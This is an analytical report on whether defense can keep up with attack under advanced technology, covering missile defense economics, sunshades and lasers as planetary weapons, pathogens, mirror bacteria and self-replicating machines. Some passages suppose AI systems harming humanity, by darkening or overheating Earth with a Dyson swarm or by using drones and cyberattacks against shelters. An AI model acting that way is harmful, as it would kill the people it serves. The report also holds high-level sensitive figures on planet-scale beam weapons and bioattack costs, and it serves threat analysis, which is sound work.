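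A rich country can sometimes afford a defense that fails the test. Ten North Korean missiles at $20 million each cost $200 million. If countering them costs 1,000 times as much, the defense costs $200 billion, less than one percent of annual American economic output. At the same ratio and price per missile, countering Russia's roughly 300 intercontinental missiles would cost $6 trillion, or about a fifth of annual output.

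Waiting until a missile's engines have burned out gives the defender more time but makes the warhead harder to pick out. The warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. With no air to slow it, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so an attacker can surround each warhead with cheap decoys. The existing American system, which has interceptors in Alaska and California, tries to intercept warheads in this phase. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* cites the American Physical Society's finding that for the next 15 years nobody can rely on the system to stop anything beyond the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles.

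Iron Dome, the Israeli system that supporters of missile defense often cite, reportedly stops 80 to 90 percent of the short-range rockets it fires at. That rate saves many lives when the rockets carry ordinary explosives. But a defense with a 90 percent chance of stopping each nuclear warhead would stop all of ten warheads only about a third of the time. The threat to Earth is more like the nuclear case, because one failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

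### Silos are easier to defend than cities

When a warhead and its decoys enter the atmosphere, the air slows the light decoys and exposes them. Very little time is left by then, so interceptors can protect only a limited area around their base, as the Arms Control Association's *Dome of Delusion* explains. This is a serious problem for a country trying to protect hundreds of cities, but less of one for a country protecting its own missiles.

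Missile silos are easier to defend than cities. A silo is underground and has thick concrete walls, so a warhead has to explode very close to destroy it. The defender can therefore wait to intercept the warhead until the decoys have dropped away and it is almost overhead. A city is large and unhardened, so a nuclear explosion several kilometers away can still kill many of its people. The defender also needs only some of its silos to survive, since a few missiles may be enough to retaliate, and it can keep secret which ones it means to save.

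An example with perfect interceptors shows how much this helps. A country has 100 silos and wants at least ten to survive. Without a defense, an attacker could destroy all of them with 100 warheads. The defender buys 20 interceptors and secretly assigns two to each of ten silos. The attacker doesn't know which ten, so to be sure of destroying every silo it has to send three warheads at each, or 300 in total. The 20 interceptors therefore offset 200 extra warheads. If an interceptor costs as much as a warhead, the ratio is 0.1, which easily passes Nitze's test.

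Now suppose the country has 100 cities and wants to save every one, and interceptors based at one city can't protect another. The attacker can send all its warheads to a single city, so each extra warhead forces the defender to add an interceptor at all 100, and the ratio is 100. The weapons are the same in both cases, so the thousandfold difference comes entirely from what the defender is trying to save.

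In 1969 President Nixon dropped a plan to defend U.S. cities in favor of Safeguard, which was meant mainly to protect missile silos. The Army completed only one site, in North Dakota, which became operational in 1975 and closed within months. Despite a favorable ratio, the system wasn't worth keeping, because the Soviet Union could add warheads and attack the radars that guided the interceptors.

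Defending Earth is much more like defending cities than defending missile silos. Earth is easily damaged, and it isn't one of many interchangeable targets, some of which a defender could sacrifice to save the rest. A civilization that had hidden humans in many places, and needed only some of them to survive, would be closer to defending silos.

### What would still hold for mature technology

Warning time will matter at any level of technology, because a deflected object moves farther off course the longer it drifts. With ten years of warning, changing an asteroid's velocity by a few millimeters per second is enough to make it miss Earth. A relativistic projectile would leave only minutes, so deflecting it would require a change of kilometers per second.

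Decoys also rely on basic physics, because light and heavy objects follow the same path through empty space no matter who built them. Better sensors could tell them apart by temperature, or by how they react to a push from a laser, but an equally advanced attacker would build better decoys. Natural asteroids are easy targets partly because they come without decoys.

Missile attackers also benefit from choosing where to strike. North Korea can launch all its missiles from one region, while American interceptors have to be spread around the globe, so each extra missile requires hundreds more satellites. The lasers that might guard Earth from relativistic projectiles would likewise have to be spread over a sphere as wide as Saturn's orbit. A laser beam travels at the speed of light, so a missile defense using lasers powerful enough to work from thousands of kilometers away would need far fewer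 satellites than one using rockets. The American Physical Society doesn't expect a laser that can destroy an intercontinental missile to be available within 15 years, but a mature civilization could have one.

Today's prices are much weaker evidence. The physicists' figures imply that an automatic defense against one solid-fuel missile would cost about 2,000 times as much as the missile. But the interceptors would weigh about 1,000 tonnes, only about 27 times as much as a Minuteman III, the American missile they used to estimate the price. If automated factories could make anything for about the same price per tonne, the cost ratio might be closer to 30 than to 2,000. The defense would still fail Nitze's test, and lifting a tonne into orbit takes more energy than throwing it at another continent, but much of the present disadvantage comes from the high cost of building military satellites.

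Launch costs already matter less than they did. Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) describes an earlier set of CBO estimates that put launch costs at $116 billion to $335 billion over 20 years. The 2026 estimate assumes a new generation of cheap rockets, and in it launch makes up less than 5 percent of the cost of the orbiting layer. A civilization with factories in space wouldn't need to lift its interceptors from the ground.

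Human reaction time would matter least, because a machine could decide whether to fire in far less than a second. Giving people 30 seconds to decide more than doubles the number of interceptors needed against a solid-fuel missile, from 1,600 to 3,600. A machine would still need time to collect evidence. The American Physical Society's automatic system waits 45 seconds after launch before it fires, to detect the missile and work out where it is going. Firing sooner would risk shooting at rockets carrying satellites.

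## Could sunlight be cut off or turned into a weapon?

Sunlight already reaches Earth at a rate of 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, whereas rocks and missiles have to bring their own energy. An attacker who controlled enough of the space around the Sun could kill most people by blocking that light or adding to it. A strong enough beam could kill in less than a second. Blocking the light would take months to kill, and a defender with its own equipment in space could probably undo the damage in time.

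### The size of a full shade

The natural place for a shade is near the first Lagrange point (L1), 1.5 million kilometers from Earth toward the Sun, where an object can keep pace with Earth and stay between the two. To hide the whole Sun from everyone on Earth, the shade must reach the straight lines that run from the edge of the Sun to the edge of Earth. Its radius is therefore

shade radius = Earth's radius + (Sun's radius − Earth's radius) × d ÷ D,

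where d is the distance from Earth to the shade and D the distance from Earth to the Sun. At L1 this comes to 6,400 + 6,900 = 13,300 kilometers. At 10 grams per square meter, about the weight of aluminum foil four micrometers thick, the shade would weigh 5.5 billion tonnes. That is as much as a rocky asteroid 1.6 kilometers wide, or roughly three years of world steel production.

Engineers have designed much smaller shades to offset global warming. *Feasibility of cooling the Earth with a cloud of small spacecraft* (Angel, 2006) proposes blocking 1.8 percent of sunlight with transparent screens that bend light slightly so that it misses Earth. The screens would have a total area of 3.4 to 9.4 million square kilometers and a mass of about 20 million tonnes. A full shade would have around a hundred times the area and nearly 300 times the mass.

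Angel chose to bend the light because sunlight pushes on whatever blocks it, which moves the balance point toward the Sun. *Optimal Sunshade Configurations for Space-Based Geoengineering near the Sun-Earth L1 Point* (Sánchez and McInnes, 2015) gives equations for this effect. By those equations, a shiny metal sheet of 10 grams per square meter would balance 7.3 million kilometers from Earth, where it would need a radius of 40,000 kilometers and weigh about 50 billion tonnes. A black sheet that gave off its heat only on the side facing Earth would be pushed much less, so it could stay 2.1 million kilometers away and weigh 8 billion tonnes.

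Tilting the surface can reduce the push further. In *Deflective Sunshades*, Marazzato, Seiler and colleagues (2026) propose aluminum cones or slats that sunlight strikes at a shallow angle. In theory, an angle of 0.09 degrees is enough to make the light miss Earth and almost eliminates the push, but the shade then needs about 630 times as much surface. They expect practical designs to fall well short of this ideal.

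An attacker could also grind up an asteroid instead of manufacturing a shade. *An extraterrestrial trigger for the mid-Ordovician ice age* describes a proposal to anchor a dust cloud at L1 with a captured asteroid's gravity. The cloud could block roughly 5 percent of sunlight, about three times what offsetting 2°C of warming would require. Dust drifts away unless something holds it there, so it suits a partial shade better than a full one.

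### How fast Earth would cool

Without sunlight, crops would stop growing on the first day. If the ground and sea gave the air no heat, it would cool by about two degrees a day at first, because Earth radiates around 240 watts per square meter and the air above each square meter stores only about 10 million joules per degree. *Influencias astronómicas sobre la evolución geológica y biológica de la tierra* (2025) finds that dry land under a thick shroud of dust would reach a new heat balance within days, while the oceans would take far longer.

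The oceans slow the cooling everywhere. In *Present-day and ice-covered equilibrium states in a comprehensive climate model*, Marotzke and Botzet (2007) simulated cutting sunlight to a ten-thousandth of its normal strength. Within about five years, the average temperature over nearly all land was −20°C or lower. Ice covered the whole ocean by year 15, and most land then fell below −100°C. When they restored full sunlight in year 12, with a third of the ocean still open, nearly all the ice melted within 25 years. When they waited until after year 19, the planet stayed frozen because ice reflects so much light. Melting the ice then took 100 times the carbon dioxide in today's air.

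Voigt and Marotzke (2009), in *The transition from the present-day climate to a modern Snowball Earth*, repeated the experiment with weaker dimming in a coarser version of the model.

| Sunlight blocked | Time until ice covers every ocean |
|---|---|
| Almost all | 14 years |
| 50 percent | 37 years |
| 25 percent | 109 years |
| 9 percent | 480 years |
| 6 percent | Not within the 1,000 years simulated |

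The last row may reflect when the simulation stopped, since the ice was still spreading very slowly. Using a different climate model, Obase (2026) found that the same 6 percent froze the planet after about 1,300 years. A patient attacker could therefore kill nearly all life on the surface with a shade far smaller than a full one, though the victims would have centuries to respond.

People would run out of food long before the oceans froze. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, put the world's stored food at about half a year's supply. They cite an estimate that if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the Sun for five years, and trade continued but nobody gave aid, about 90 percent of the war's survivors would die. Islands such as New Zealand do best in these scenarios, according to *No Place to Hide?*, partly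 because the sea keeps them warmer, but their fields would be useless in complete darkness.

### Living without sunlight

Denkenberger and colleagues argue that foods that need little or no sunlight could supply everyone's calories several times over. Some, such as mushrooms and sugar from wood, would use up dead plants. Others come from bacteria that feed on methane or hydrogen, and could be produced for as long as there was energy to run the factories.

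Fasihi, Jouzi and colleagues (2025), in *Global potential of sustainable single-cell protein based on variable renewable electricity*, study one such method, which makes protein from air, water and electricity. They expect the price to fall from about €6 per kilogram in 2028 to just over €2 by 2050 at the best sites. But their plan produces only 30 million tonnes a year by then, two or three percent of what eight billion people would need if they ate nothing else. The factories would also need nuclear or geothermal energy, because the plan relies on solar and wind power, which would both fail under a full shade.

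If a quarter of the electricity ended up as food energy, feeding everyone this way would take about 3 terawatts, close to the average output of all the world's power stations today. Growing crops under lamps would take far more. The table compares these options with the sunlight Earth receives now. It leaves out the energy to build and heat shelters.

| Replacement | Power | Share of Earth's present sunlight | What it preserves |
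|---|---|---|---|
| Food from bacteria | 3 terawatts | One part in 54,000 | People in shelters |
| Crops under efficient lamps | 130 terawatts | One part in 1,300 | People in shelters, with familiar food |
| A full artificial sun | 173,000 terawatts | All of it | Earth much as it is |

*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) describes how a civilization might build the artificial sun. Harry wants to save Earth from the Sun, which will grow too bright for life in about a billion years. He would block sunlight completely and replace it with power from fusion reactors floating in Jupiter's atmosphere. A laser array 15 kilometers wide would send that power to Earth. By his energy figures, the reactors would burn 1.3 tonnes of hydrogen and helium a second, though he gives 300 kilograms. The giant planets hold enough of this fuel for nine million billion years.

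Mirrors would be much simpler if the Sun were still shining beyond the shade. Full sunlight would begin about 20,000 kilometers to the side of Earth, and mirrors there could reflect it onto Earth. At 10 grams per square meter, replacing all of Earth's sunlight would take about 1.8 billion tonnes of mirrors, a third of the mass of the smallest full shade. Lighting only enough greenhouses to feed everyone would take less than a million tonnes.

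The attacker could also try to shade the mirrors. But if the defender moved them 100,000 kilometers out, a shade that covered them would need more than 60 times its original area, while the mirrors would weigh the same. Measured by mass, the cost-exchange ratio starts at about a third and falls as the mirrors move outward.

### Why a shade is a poor weapon

A shade twice as wide as Earth is impossible to hide, because it has to block the Sun to work. It would dim the Sun gradually as it grew, giving the defender more time. Melting all 5.5 billion tonnes of an aluminum shade would take less energy than humanity uses in four days, if the metal absorbed all of it. Shiny aluminum reflects about nine tenths of the light that hits it, so melting the shade with a laser would take around ten times as much energy.

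Puncturing the shade would achieve little, since each hole lets through only the light that falls on it. Cutting a supporting cable might do more. One design that Harry adapts hangs the shade from a counterweight on a cable more than a million kilometers long. An attacker expecting resistance would use a cloud of small independent craft, like Angel's, instead of a single shade, because the defender would have to destroy a large share of them one by one.

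Only a defender who can reach L1, just five light-seconds from Earth, has these advantages. People confined to the ground could not remove a shade that had armed guards. The guards would then be a greater threat than the shade, and anyone able to keep a defender out of the space around Earth probably has faster ways to kill the people on it.

### A swarm that leaves room for Earth

An AI could also darken Earth without meaning any harm, by surrounding the Sun with collectors. If the collectors lay inside Earth's orbit, used all the energy they caught and gave off their waste heat evenly in every direction, Earth would receive as much power as it does now, but as infrared. The average temperature might settle around 5°C, and plants would die without visible light.

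Sparing Earth would require a gap in the swarm. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* points out that the gap would have to follow Earth, even though collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster. At half of Earth's distance from the Sun, collectors would cross the line between the Sun and Earth at 27 kilometers per second, and a hole fixed in the swarm would line up with Earth only once every 200 days. Each collector could instead turn edge-on for the roughly seven hours it took to cross the line, then turn back.

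A gap also lets out far more light than Earth receives. A gap at half of Earth's distance from the Sun would need a radius of 350,000 kilometers for people to see the whole Sun, and about one part in 180,000 of the Sun's output would pass through it. That is 12,000 times the one part in 2.2 billion that Yudkowsky counts as the energy lost by leaving a hole for Earth. Nearly all of the extra light would miss the planet, so a second set of collectors beyond Earth's orbit could catch it. Yudkowsky's figure is therefore a fair estimate of the energy lost only if the AI builds that second set.

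The swarm's waste heat is more dangerous than the gap. If sunlight came through the gap and the rest of the swarm gave off heat evenly, Earth would receive about twice as much power as it does now. Harry places the inner edge of the habitable zone at 0.95 AU, where sunlight is 11 percent stronger than on Earth. To keep Earth within that limit, the swarm would have to divert about nine tenths of the waste heat that would otherwise reach the planet.

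Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, concludes that life on Earth could survive a swarm of solar panels around the Sun only if the swarm were beyond Earth's orbit, and even then the planet would warm. A complete swarm there would warm Earth by 140°C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters therefore settles on a partial swarm more than twice as far from the Sun as Earth is. Its panels would cover 22 percent of the sky around the Sun, pv magazine reports. They would turn 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3°C, but would need nearly twice the Moon's mass in silicon.

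Peters's limit treats the swarm as a plain warm surface. If it applied to every swarm, an AI that wanted to keep Earth livable would have to give up most of the Sun's power rather than a billionth of it. But a flat radiator gives off almost no heat in the direction of its edge, so an AI could keep each radiator edge-on to Earth as it orbited the Sun. This takes steering and some extra hardware but hardly any energy, and the steering would have to keep working for as long as people lived on Earth. Even without a laser, a swarm's owner who wanted to kill them could roughly triple the power Earth receives by turning every radiator to face the planet.

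### How tightly a beam can focus

A laser beam spreads as it travels because light is a wave. The best that any lens, mirror or array of lasers can do is

spot radius = 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ aperture,

where the aperture is the width of the device sending the beam. The table gives the aperture needed for infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometer.

| Distance to Earth | Aperture to cover Earth's disc | Aperture for a spot 300 kilometers in radius |
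|---|---|---|
| 1 AU | 3 centimeters | 60 centimeters |
| The nearest star | 7.7 kilometers | 160 kilometers |
| The center of the Milky Way | 47,000 kilometers | 1 million kilometers |
| Andromeda | 4.5 million kilometers | 96 million kilometers |

The bottom right entry is the aperture that Millidge's intergalactic laser would need.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* objects that lasers spread across a galaxy could not coordinate during a battle, because no signal between them can travel faster than light. This is an obstacle to hitting a target that dodges. But an attacker can calculate a planet's position in advance, so the lasers could follow a schedule agreed thousands of years earlier.

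Inside the solar system, the size of the weapon depends on how much power the equipment can handle, not on focusing. Harry assumes that a laser array can emit about a gigawatt per square meter, so doubling Earth's sunlight takes an array 15 kilometers wide. An array of that size around the nearest star could also do this, since focusing from that distance requires a width of only 7.7 kilometers.

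### The same light as a weapon

Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so doubling its sunlight would take only that much again. *The Total Solar Irradiance variability in the Evolutionary Timescale* (2021) cites an older calculation that the oceans would evaporate completely at 1.4 times today's sunlight. Even at double today's sunlight, this would take more than six centuries because there is so much water to heat. The air over land would warm much faster, by about two degrees a day at first, so most people would survive only for weeks.

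A stronger beam would leave no time to respond. With a millionth of the Sun's output, an attacker could light one side of Earth at 2,200 times the strength of sunlight, or 3 million watts per square meter. Anyone outdoors under a clear sky would suffer severe burns in about a tenth of a second. Half an hour of the beam would deliver enough energy to heat all the air on Earth by around 100°C. An array emitting a gigawatt per square meter would have to be 700 kilometers wide to produce this beam, and a civilization that sent power between planets might already have one that size.

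Equipment built to protect Earth could do similar damage. From Jupiter's distance, Harry's artificial sun could focus all of Earth's replacement sunlight on a spot about 60 meters wide if its lasers worked as a single array. Centauri Dreams' *Sunshade* (2023) describes a climate shade that would divert 5.6 × 10¹⁵ watts, and the physicist Gregory Matloff suggests using that power for lasers against asteroids. Pointed at Earth, the same power could light an area 600 kilometers across at about 15 times the strength of sunlight. Sagan and Ostro's warning about asteroid deflection applies here too, and a laser can change targets far faster than an asteroid can.

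### Mirrors, dust and rock as shields

A beam arrives with no warning, so a shield must be in place before the beam is fired. A mirrored shell around Earth, 10,000 kilometers in radius, would have a mass of 13 billion tonnes at 10 grams per square meter. It would need an opening for sunlight, and an attacker could place a laser in front of the Sun and fire through the opening. A coating that reflected only the laser's color would let sunlight in, but the attacker could switch the laser to another color. Shutters might work if they closed within about a tenth of a second of the light growing too bright.

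The mirror must also survive the beam. At 3 million watts per square meter, a surface that absorbed 1 percent of the light and shed its heat from the back would settle at 580°C, just below the melting point of aluminum. One that absorbed 5 percent would reach 1,000°C and melt.

Light pressure at that strength would move even a perfect mirror. It would accelerate a shell weighing 10 grams per square meter at 2 meters per second squared, driving it into Earth in about half an hour. Harry's plans include an emergency reflector, a million-tonne sheet that could hover 2,000 kilometers up for a month if the main shade failed. It would weigh only 5 milligrams per square meter, so the same beam would blow it into the atmosphere in less than a minute.

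To hold out for half a day without engines, the shell would need nearly 500 times its original mass, or about 6 trillion tonnes. Collectors that gathered a millionth of the Sun's output at Earth's distance would weigh about half as much, if they were as light per square metre as the original shell and wasted no energy. By mass, the cost-exchange ratio is around 2. It could be lower if the collectors were inefficient, and much higher if they were nearer the Sun, where the same area catches more light. The attacker could also use its collectors for peaceful purposes, whereas the shell would be useful only during an attack.

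Dust needs no assembly, and about 2 billion tonnes of fine grains could block 99 percent of a beam coming from one direction. Under the strongest beam considered here, the grains would reach about 1,600°C, hot enough to melt rock and start to evaporate it. Dust would do better against a beam that only doubled Earth's sunlight, but the cloud would drift and might block the Sun too.

Rock is the best shield for people underground. Heat takes roughly three years to soak through 10 meters of solid rock and about 30,000 years to soak through a kilometer. The beam that burned people in a tenth of a second would melt the surface, but a deep shelter would stay cool for a long time. The rock would also trap the shelter's own heat. A person who used 500 watts for food, light and air would warm about 700 cubic meters of rock by 10°C every year, because the heat could not escape through the molten ground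 above.

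## Can human bodies be protected from engineered pathogens and tiny replicating machines?

People in a deep shelter could survive a beam that melted the ground above them, but a disease could still get in through the air supply or an infected person. Pathogens are small enough to slip past defenses built against rocks and lasers. They also multiply after they arrive, so the attacker has to supply almost none of the mass or energy. Self-replicating machines would have the same advantages. A mature civilization would need little energy or material to keep both out of human bodies, but doing so could take away much of people's freedom.

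### Why biology looks like the worst case

If infections double every three days, one infection becomes eight billion after 33 doublings, or about 100 days. The victims' bodies copy the pathogen, so the size of the attack hardly depends on the attacker's budget. People's immune systems are also similar, so a disease that defeats one person's defenses can probably defeat most people's. The disease may also spread unnoticed, as HIV did for decades before doctors discovered it in the 1980s, because severe symptoms usually take eight to ten years to appear.

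Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who then ran Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program, compared the costs of attack and defense in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States spent well over $1 billion on enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. A researcher later recreated a related virus, horsepox, for about $100,000. That makes the cost-exchange ratio about 10,000, or 1,000 if other expenses raise the attacker's cost tenfold. Either ratio is at least as bad for the defender as the one for stopping North Korean missiles from orbit.

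The ratio is this bad because a vaccine works against only one disease or a few related ones. Suppose an attacker made 100 different viruses at $1 million each. Stockpiling a $1 billion vaccine against each one would cost $100 billion. The defender also could not know which vaccines to buy, since Soviet weapons scientists produced plague that resisted 16 antibiotics, and a mousepox virus altered by Australian researchers killed even vaccinated mice. A defense that worked against any disease would improve the ratio, because the defender would have to buy it only once.

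### Masks and clean rooms

Snyder-Beattie argues that such a defense exists. A pathogen has to enter a body to do harm, and something small enough to float into a lung can't push its way through a wall. Heat, ultraviolet light and disinfectants also easily destroy things that small. He imagines one person in a box, where an attacker and a defender can each release whatever they like, and the attacker probably wins. But if ten people sit in ten connected boxes and the attacker can reach only the first, the defender can block the connections and save most of the others.

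In an earlier forum essay, Snyder-Beattie and Alley call protective equipment "defensively stable", because redesigning a pathogen might well help it defeat a drug but does little to get it past a physical barrier. The lungs need the most protection because they have about 10,000 times the surface area of the eyes and nobody can stop breathing for long. *The Four Pillars*, the written version of Snyder-Beattie's plan, compares the available equipment. A protection factor of 100 means that one particle in 100 gets through.

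| Equipment | Protection factor | Price per unit | Cost per person per day over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–0.10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–1 | $0.25–0.50 |
| Reusable rubber respirator | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 | $0.10–0.50 |
| Powered respirator | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 | $5–15 |
| Sealed suit with its own air | About 1 million | $2,000–10,000 | $50–100 |

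Snyder-Beattie favors the reusable respirator. Its filters last six months, it can be stored for about 20 years, and he expects mass production to bring the price down to $10. If the mask also filters exhaled air, two people who both wear one reduce the particles passing between them by a factor of 10,000. He thinks that would stop any disease that spreads from person to person through the air.

At $10 each, respirators for everyone in the United States would cost $3.4 billion. Against the attacker with 100 viruses, they lower the ratio from 1,000 to 34, and the ratio keeps falling with every virus the attacker adds. Respirators for eight billion people would cost $80 billion, or $4 billion a year over their storage life, which is about 0.003% of world economic output.

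These figures leave out most of the cost of an emergency. If an outbreak shut down half the American economy, the losses would be about $41 billion a day, or twelve times the price of the respirators. An attacker could cause such losses even if nobody died, by releasing something frightening enough.

People also have to wear the masks. If some people never do, and everyone else's masks work almost perfectly, then

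new infections per case ≈ infections per case without masks × share of people without masks.

An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Someone with measles can infect as many as 18 others in a population without immunity, so about 94 percent of people would have to wear masks to stop an equally contagious disease. Snyder-Beattie expects people to cooperate if infection means almost certain death, but he admits he has never worn his own respirator for a full working week.

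Masks have to come off for meals and sleep, so people need rooms with clean air too. Vapors of certain glycols, the chemicals in theatrical fog, kill airborne germs at concentrations that seem safe to breathe. Studies in military barracks in the 1940s found that they reduced airborne germs by up to 10,000-fold. Snyder-Beattie expects only about 30-fold in an ordinary building, because the vapor escapes with the air. Filters may work better. A fan that blows filtered air into a room raises the pressure slightly, so air leaks out through the cracks instead of in. Laboratories keep mice without immune systems alive this way, and David Vetter, a boy born with almost no immune defenses, lived for 12 years in a sterile plastic enclosure.

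Snyder-Beattie says about 60 percent of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a fine filter. *The Four Pillars* sets a goal of letting ordinary people convert a building within two weeks, using materials they have or can get from a stockpile, so that at most one germ in 1,000 gets in. Nobody had shown that people could do this. Germicidal lamps are another option, especially those using far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light that seems to do little harm to skin and eyes. Snyder-Beattie wants more studies of the lamps and doubts they could be installed everywhere within two years.

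### Can detection and vaccines keep up?

Masks help only if people know when to put them on. Hospitals can quickly detect a new disease that makes people sick in an unusual way, and scientists sequenced the virus that causes COVID-19 within two weeks of the first known cluster. A disease with a long phase without symptoms has to be detected differently. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, an American project, sequences genetic material in wastewater from more than 20 sites and looks for anything suspicious. Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of 2025 it would be able to detect a new pathogen before it had infected one percent of a population.

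If infections doubled every three days, detecting the disease once one percent of the population had been infected would leave 17 days until half had caught it. *The Four Pillars* sets a target of 0.1 percent, which would leave 27 days and cost up to $100 million a year. Each tenfold improvement in sensitivity therefore gains only ten days but requires roughly ten times as much sequencing.

Vaccines are far slower. The first COVID-19 vaccines took almost a year, and the international goal is now 100 days. If infections doubled every three days, a vaccine begun on the day of the first infection would meet that goal just as the last person caught the disease. But if masks and clean air lengthened the doubling time to 12 days, detecting the disease when 0.1 percent of people were infected would leave 108 days, enough for a 100-day vaccine. Mass vaccination would still take more time, and vaccines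 for some diseases take much longer to develop. Researchers have worked on an HIV vaccine for 40 years without success because the virus attacks the immune cells that a vaccine relies on.

Snyder-Beattie thinks the first three parts of his plan (respirators, clean buildings and detection) could be in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. The only large government order for the respirators that he knew of came from the US Department of Defense. The plan is designed only for a biological attack. He concedes that it would fail against disease combined with nuclear war, and that an AI might also use cyberattacks or send drones to kill people in their protected buildings.

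### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet, would be the hardest known test for these defenses. Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses left-handed building blocks for its proteins and right-handed ones for its DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. The immune systems of people, animals and plants recognize molecules largely by their shape, so they might all fail to respond to it. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not harm it either.

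In December 2024 a group of scientists, including several who had once hoped to create mirror organisms, published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and urged others not to make one. Much of their case extrapolates from known biology, and no one can fully test it without creating the organism. Dr. Perrin, an immunologist quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), thought the discussion neglected how the immune system might respond and how many drugs might help. Mirror bacteria would also find fewer nutrients they could use. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10 percent but no more than 80.

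If the warning is right, most medical defenses would fail. Many antibiotics depend on the handedness of their target. Even if mirror versions worked, everyone might have to take them daily for life, and Snyder-Beattie estimates that all US antibiotic production would cover only about a tenth of the country. Filters, heat and bleach would still work because they don't depend on handedness. When two people both wear respirators with a protection factor of 100, transmission between them falls 10,000-fold. But people would catch these bacteria from soil and dust, so only their own respirator would help, and a 100-fold reduction might not be enough.

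Powered respirators for everyone would cost between $15 trillion and $44 trillion a year at today's prices, or about 12 to 37 percent of world output. Sealed suits would cost more than total world output. The shelters in Finland and Switzerland, some of the best in the world, could hold about 0.2 percent of humanity. Crops might also die, and people would then need the same kind of food factories that could feed them without sunlight.

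Preventing anyone from making mirror bacteria is therefore worth far more than preparing for them, and the warning has had some effect. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* describes a 2025 statement, signed at a conference on the future of biotechnology, that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders. In July 2026, ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) banned US federal funding for creating mirror organisms. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that the policy does not prohibit all privately funded work.

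No binding global ban on creating mirror life exists, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (2026). Scientists also disagree about which earlier steps to forbid, because mirror molecules that can't reproduce make useful drugs. Meanwhile, in 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled an ordinary, non-mirror synthetic cell from nonliving parts, and it grew and divided for a few generations. Tests for mirror life are less advanced. Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* reports a proposal to identify it by how its molecules twist light, but researchers haven't yet tried this on real cells.

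### How much of the attacker's advantage is permanent?

In their survey of conflicts between hostile and defensive AI systems, otto.barten and Martin rate biology "strongly offense dominant" at present, their worst rating for any domain. They call their ratings speculative. The uncertainties they list include whether detection can keep pace with the creation of new pathogens, and whether people would accept vaccines that spread from person to person. Such vaccines might keep up with an epidemic, but they would also reach people who had not consented. The authors also expect that defensive AI would have to obey laws that an attacker could ignore.

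Much of defenders' present disadvantage comes from not having prepared. Governments could stockpile masks, filter the air in public buildings and sequence more wastewater without inventing anything. Snyder-Beattie says fewer than 100 people work full-time on defending against the worst biological threats. Barten and Martin think biosecurity already gets plenty of attention, but most specialists work on ordinary outbreaks.

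Attackers will keep other advantages as long as people have bodies like ours. Pathogens will still use their victims' bodies to copy themselves, and attackers will choose when to strike. Human immune systems stay much the same while the tools for attacking them improve, so Snyder-Beattie does not assume that medicine alone will always keep up.

He does think that medicine may eventually favor defense. His "wrench hypothesis" is that anything that copies itself must take in raw materials and process them with delicate parts, so some molecule should always be able to jam those parts, as antibiotics do. The defender moves second and can look for that molecule once the attacker's design is known. An attacker could use the same methods to find new poisons for humans, but poisons don't copy themselves. The hypothesis is untested, and even if it is right, barriers would have to limit deaths while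 the defender found the molecule, checked that it was safe and delivered it.

Barriers also limit what a rich attacker gains by spending more. A defender needs far more lasers to stop a thousand projectiles than to stop one, but a good filter stops a thousand kinds of germ about as well as it stops one. The cost of protection therefore depends mainly on how many people need it. Attackers may always have the advantage in cost per attack, but protecting everyone could still become affordable.

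### Machines that eat the biosphere

An attacker with mature technology could also use self-replicating machines. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of bacteria that fed on living things and copied themselves, reducing the biosphere to dust within days. People in the field already called this threat the gray goo problem, he wrote. He proposed "active shields", automatic defenses made of equally small machines that would patrol the environment and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy germs.

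*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) gave the first detailed numbers. Freitas estimates that the simplest machine able to eat any kind of living matter would have about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. At that rate, one machine and its copies could in theory consume all life on Earth in about two hours. The copies would need about a month to spread everywhere on a wind of 10 meters per second, but an attacker who released machines at a million sites could cut that to 40 minutes.

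Heat slows them down much more. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machines releases about 100 megajoules, so trillions of tonnes of living matter can't disappear in two hours without cooking whatever is left. A planet sheds heat faster as it warms, which gives

time for the last doubling = heat released ÷ (heat Earth radiates at the higher temperature − sunlight absorbed).

The table converts his results into degrees of warming. The right-hand column shows the warming if the machines wasted only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which Drexler thought might be possible in theory.

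| Warming of Earth | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 39°C | 46 days | About an hour |
| 92°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

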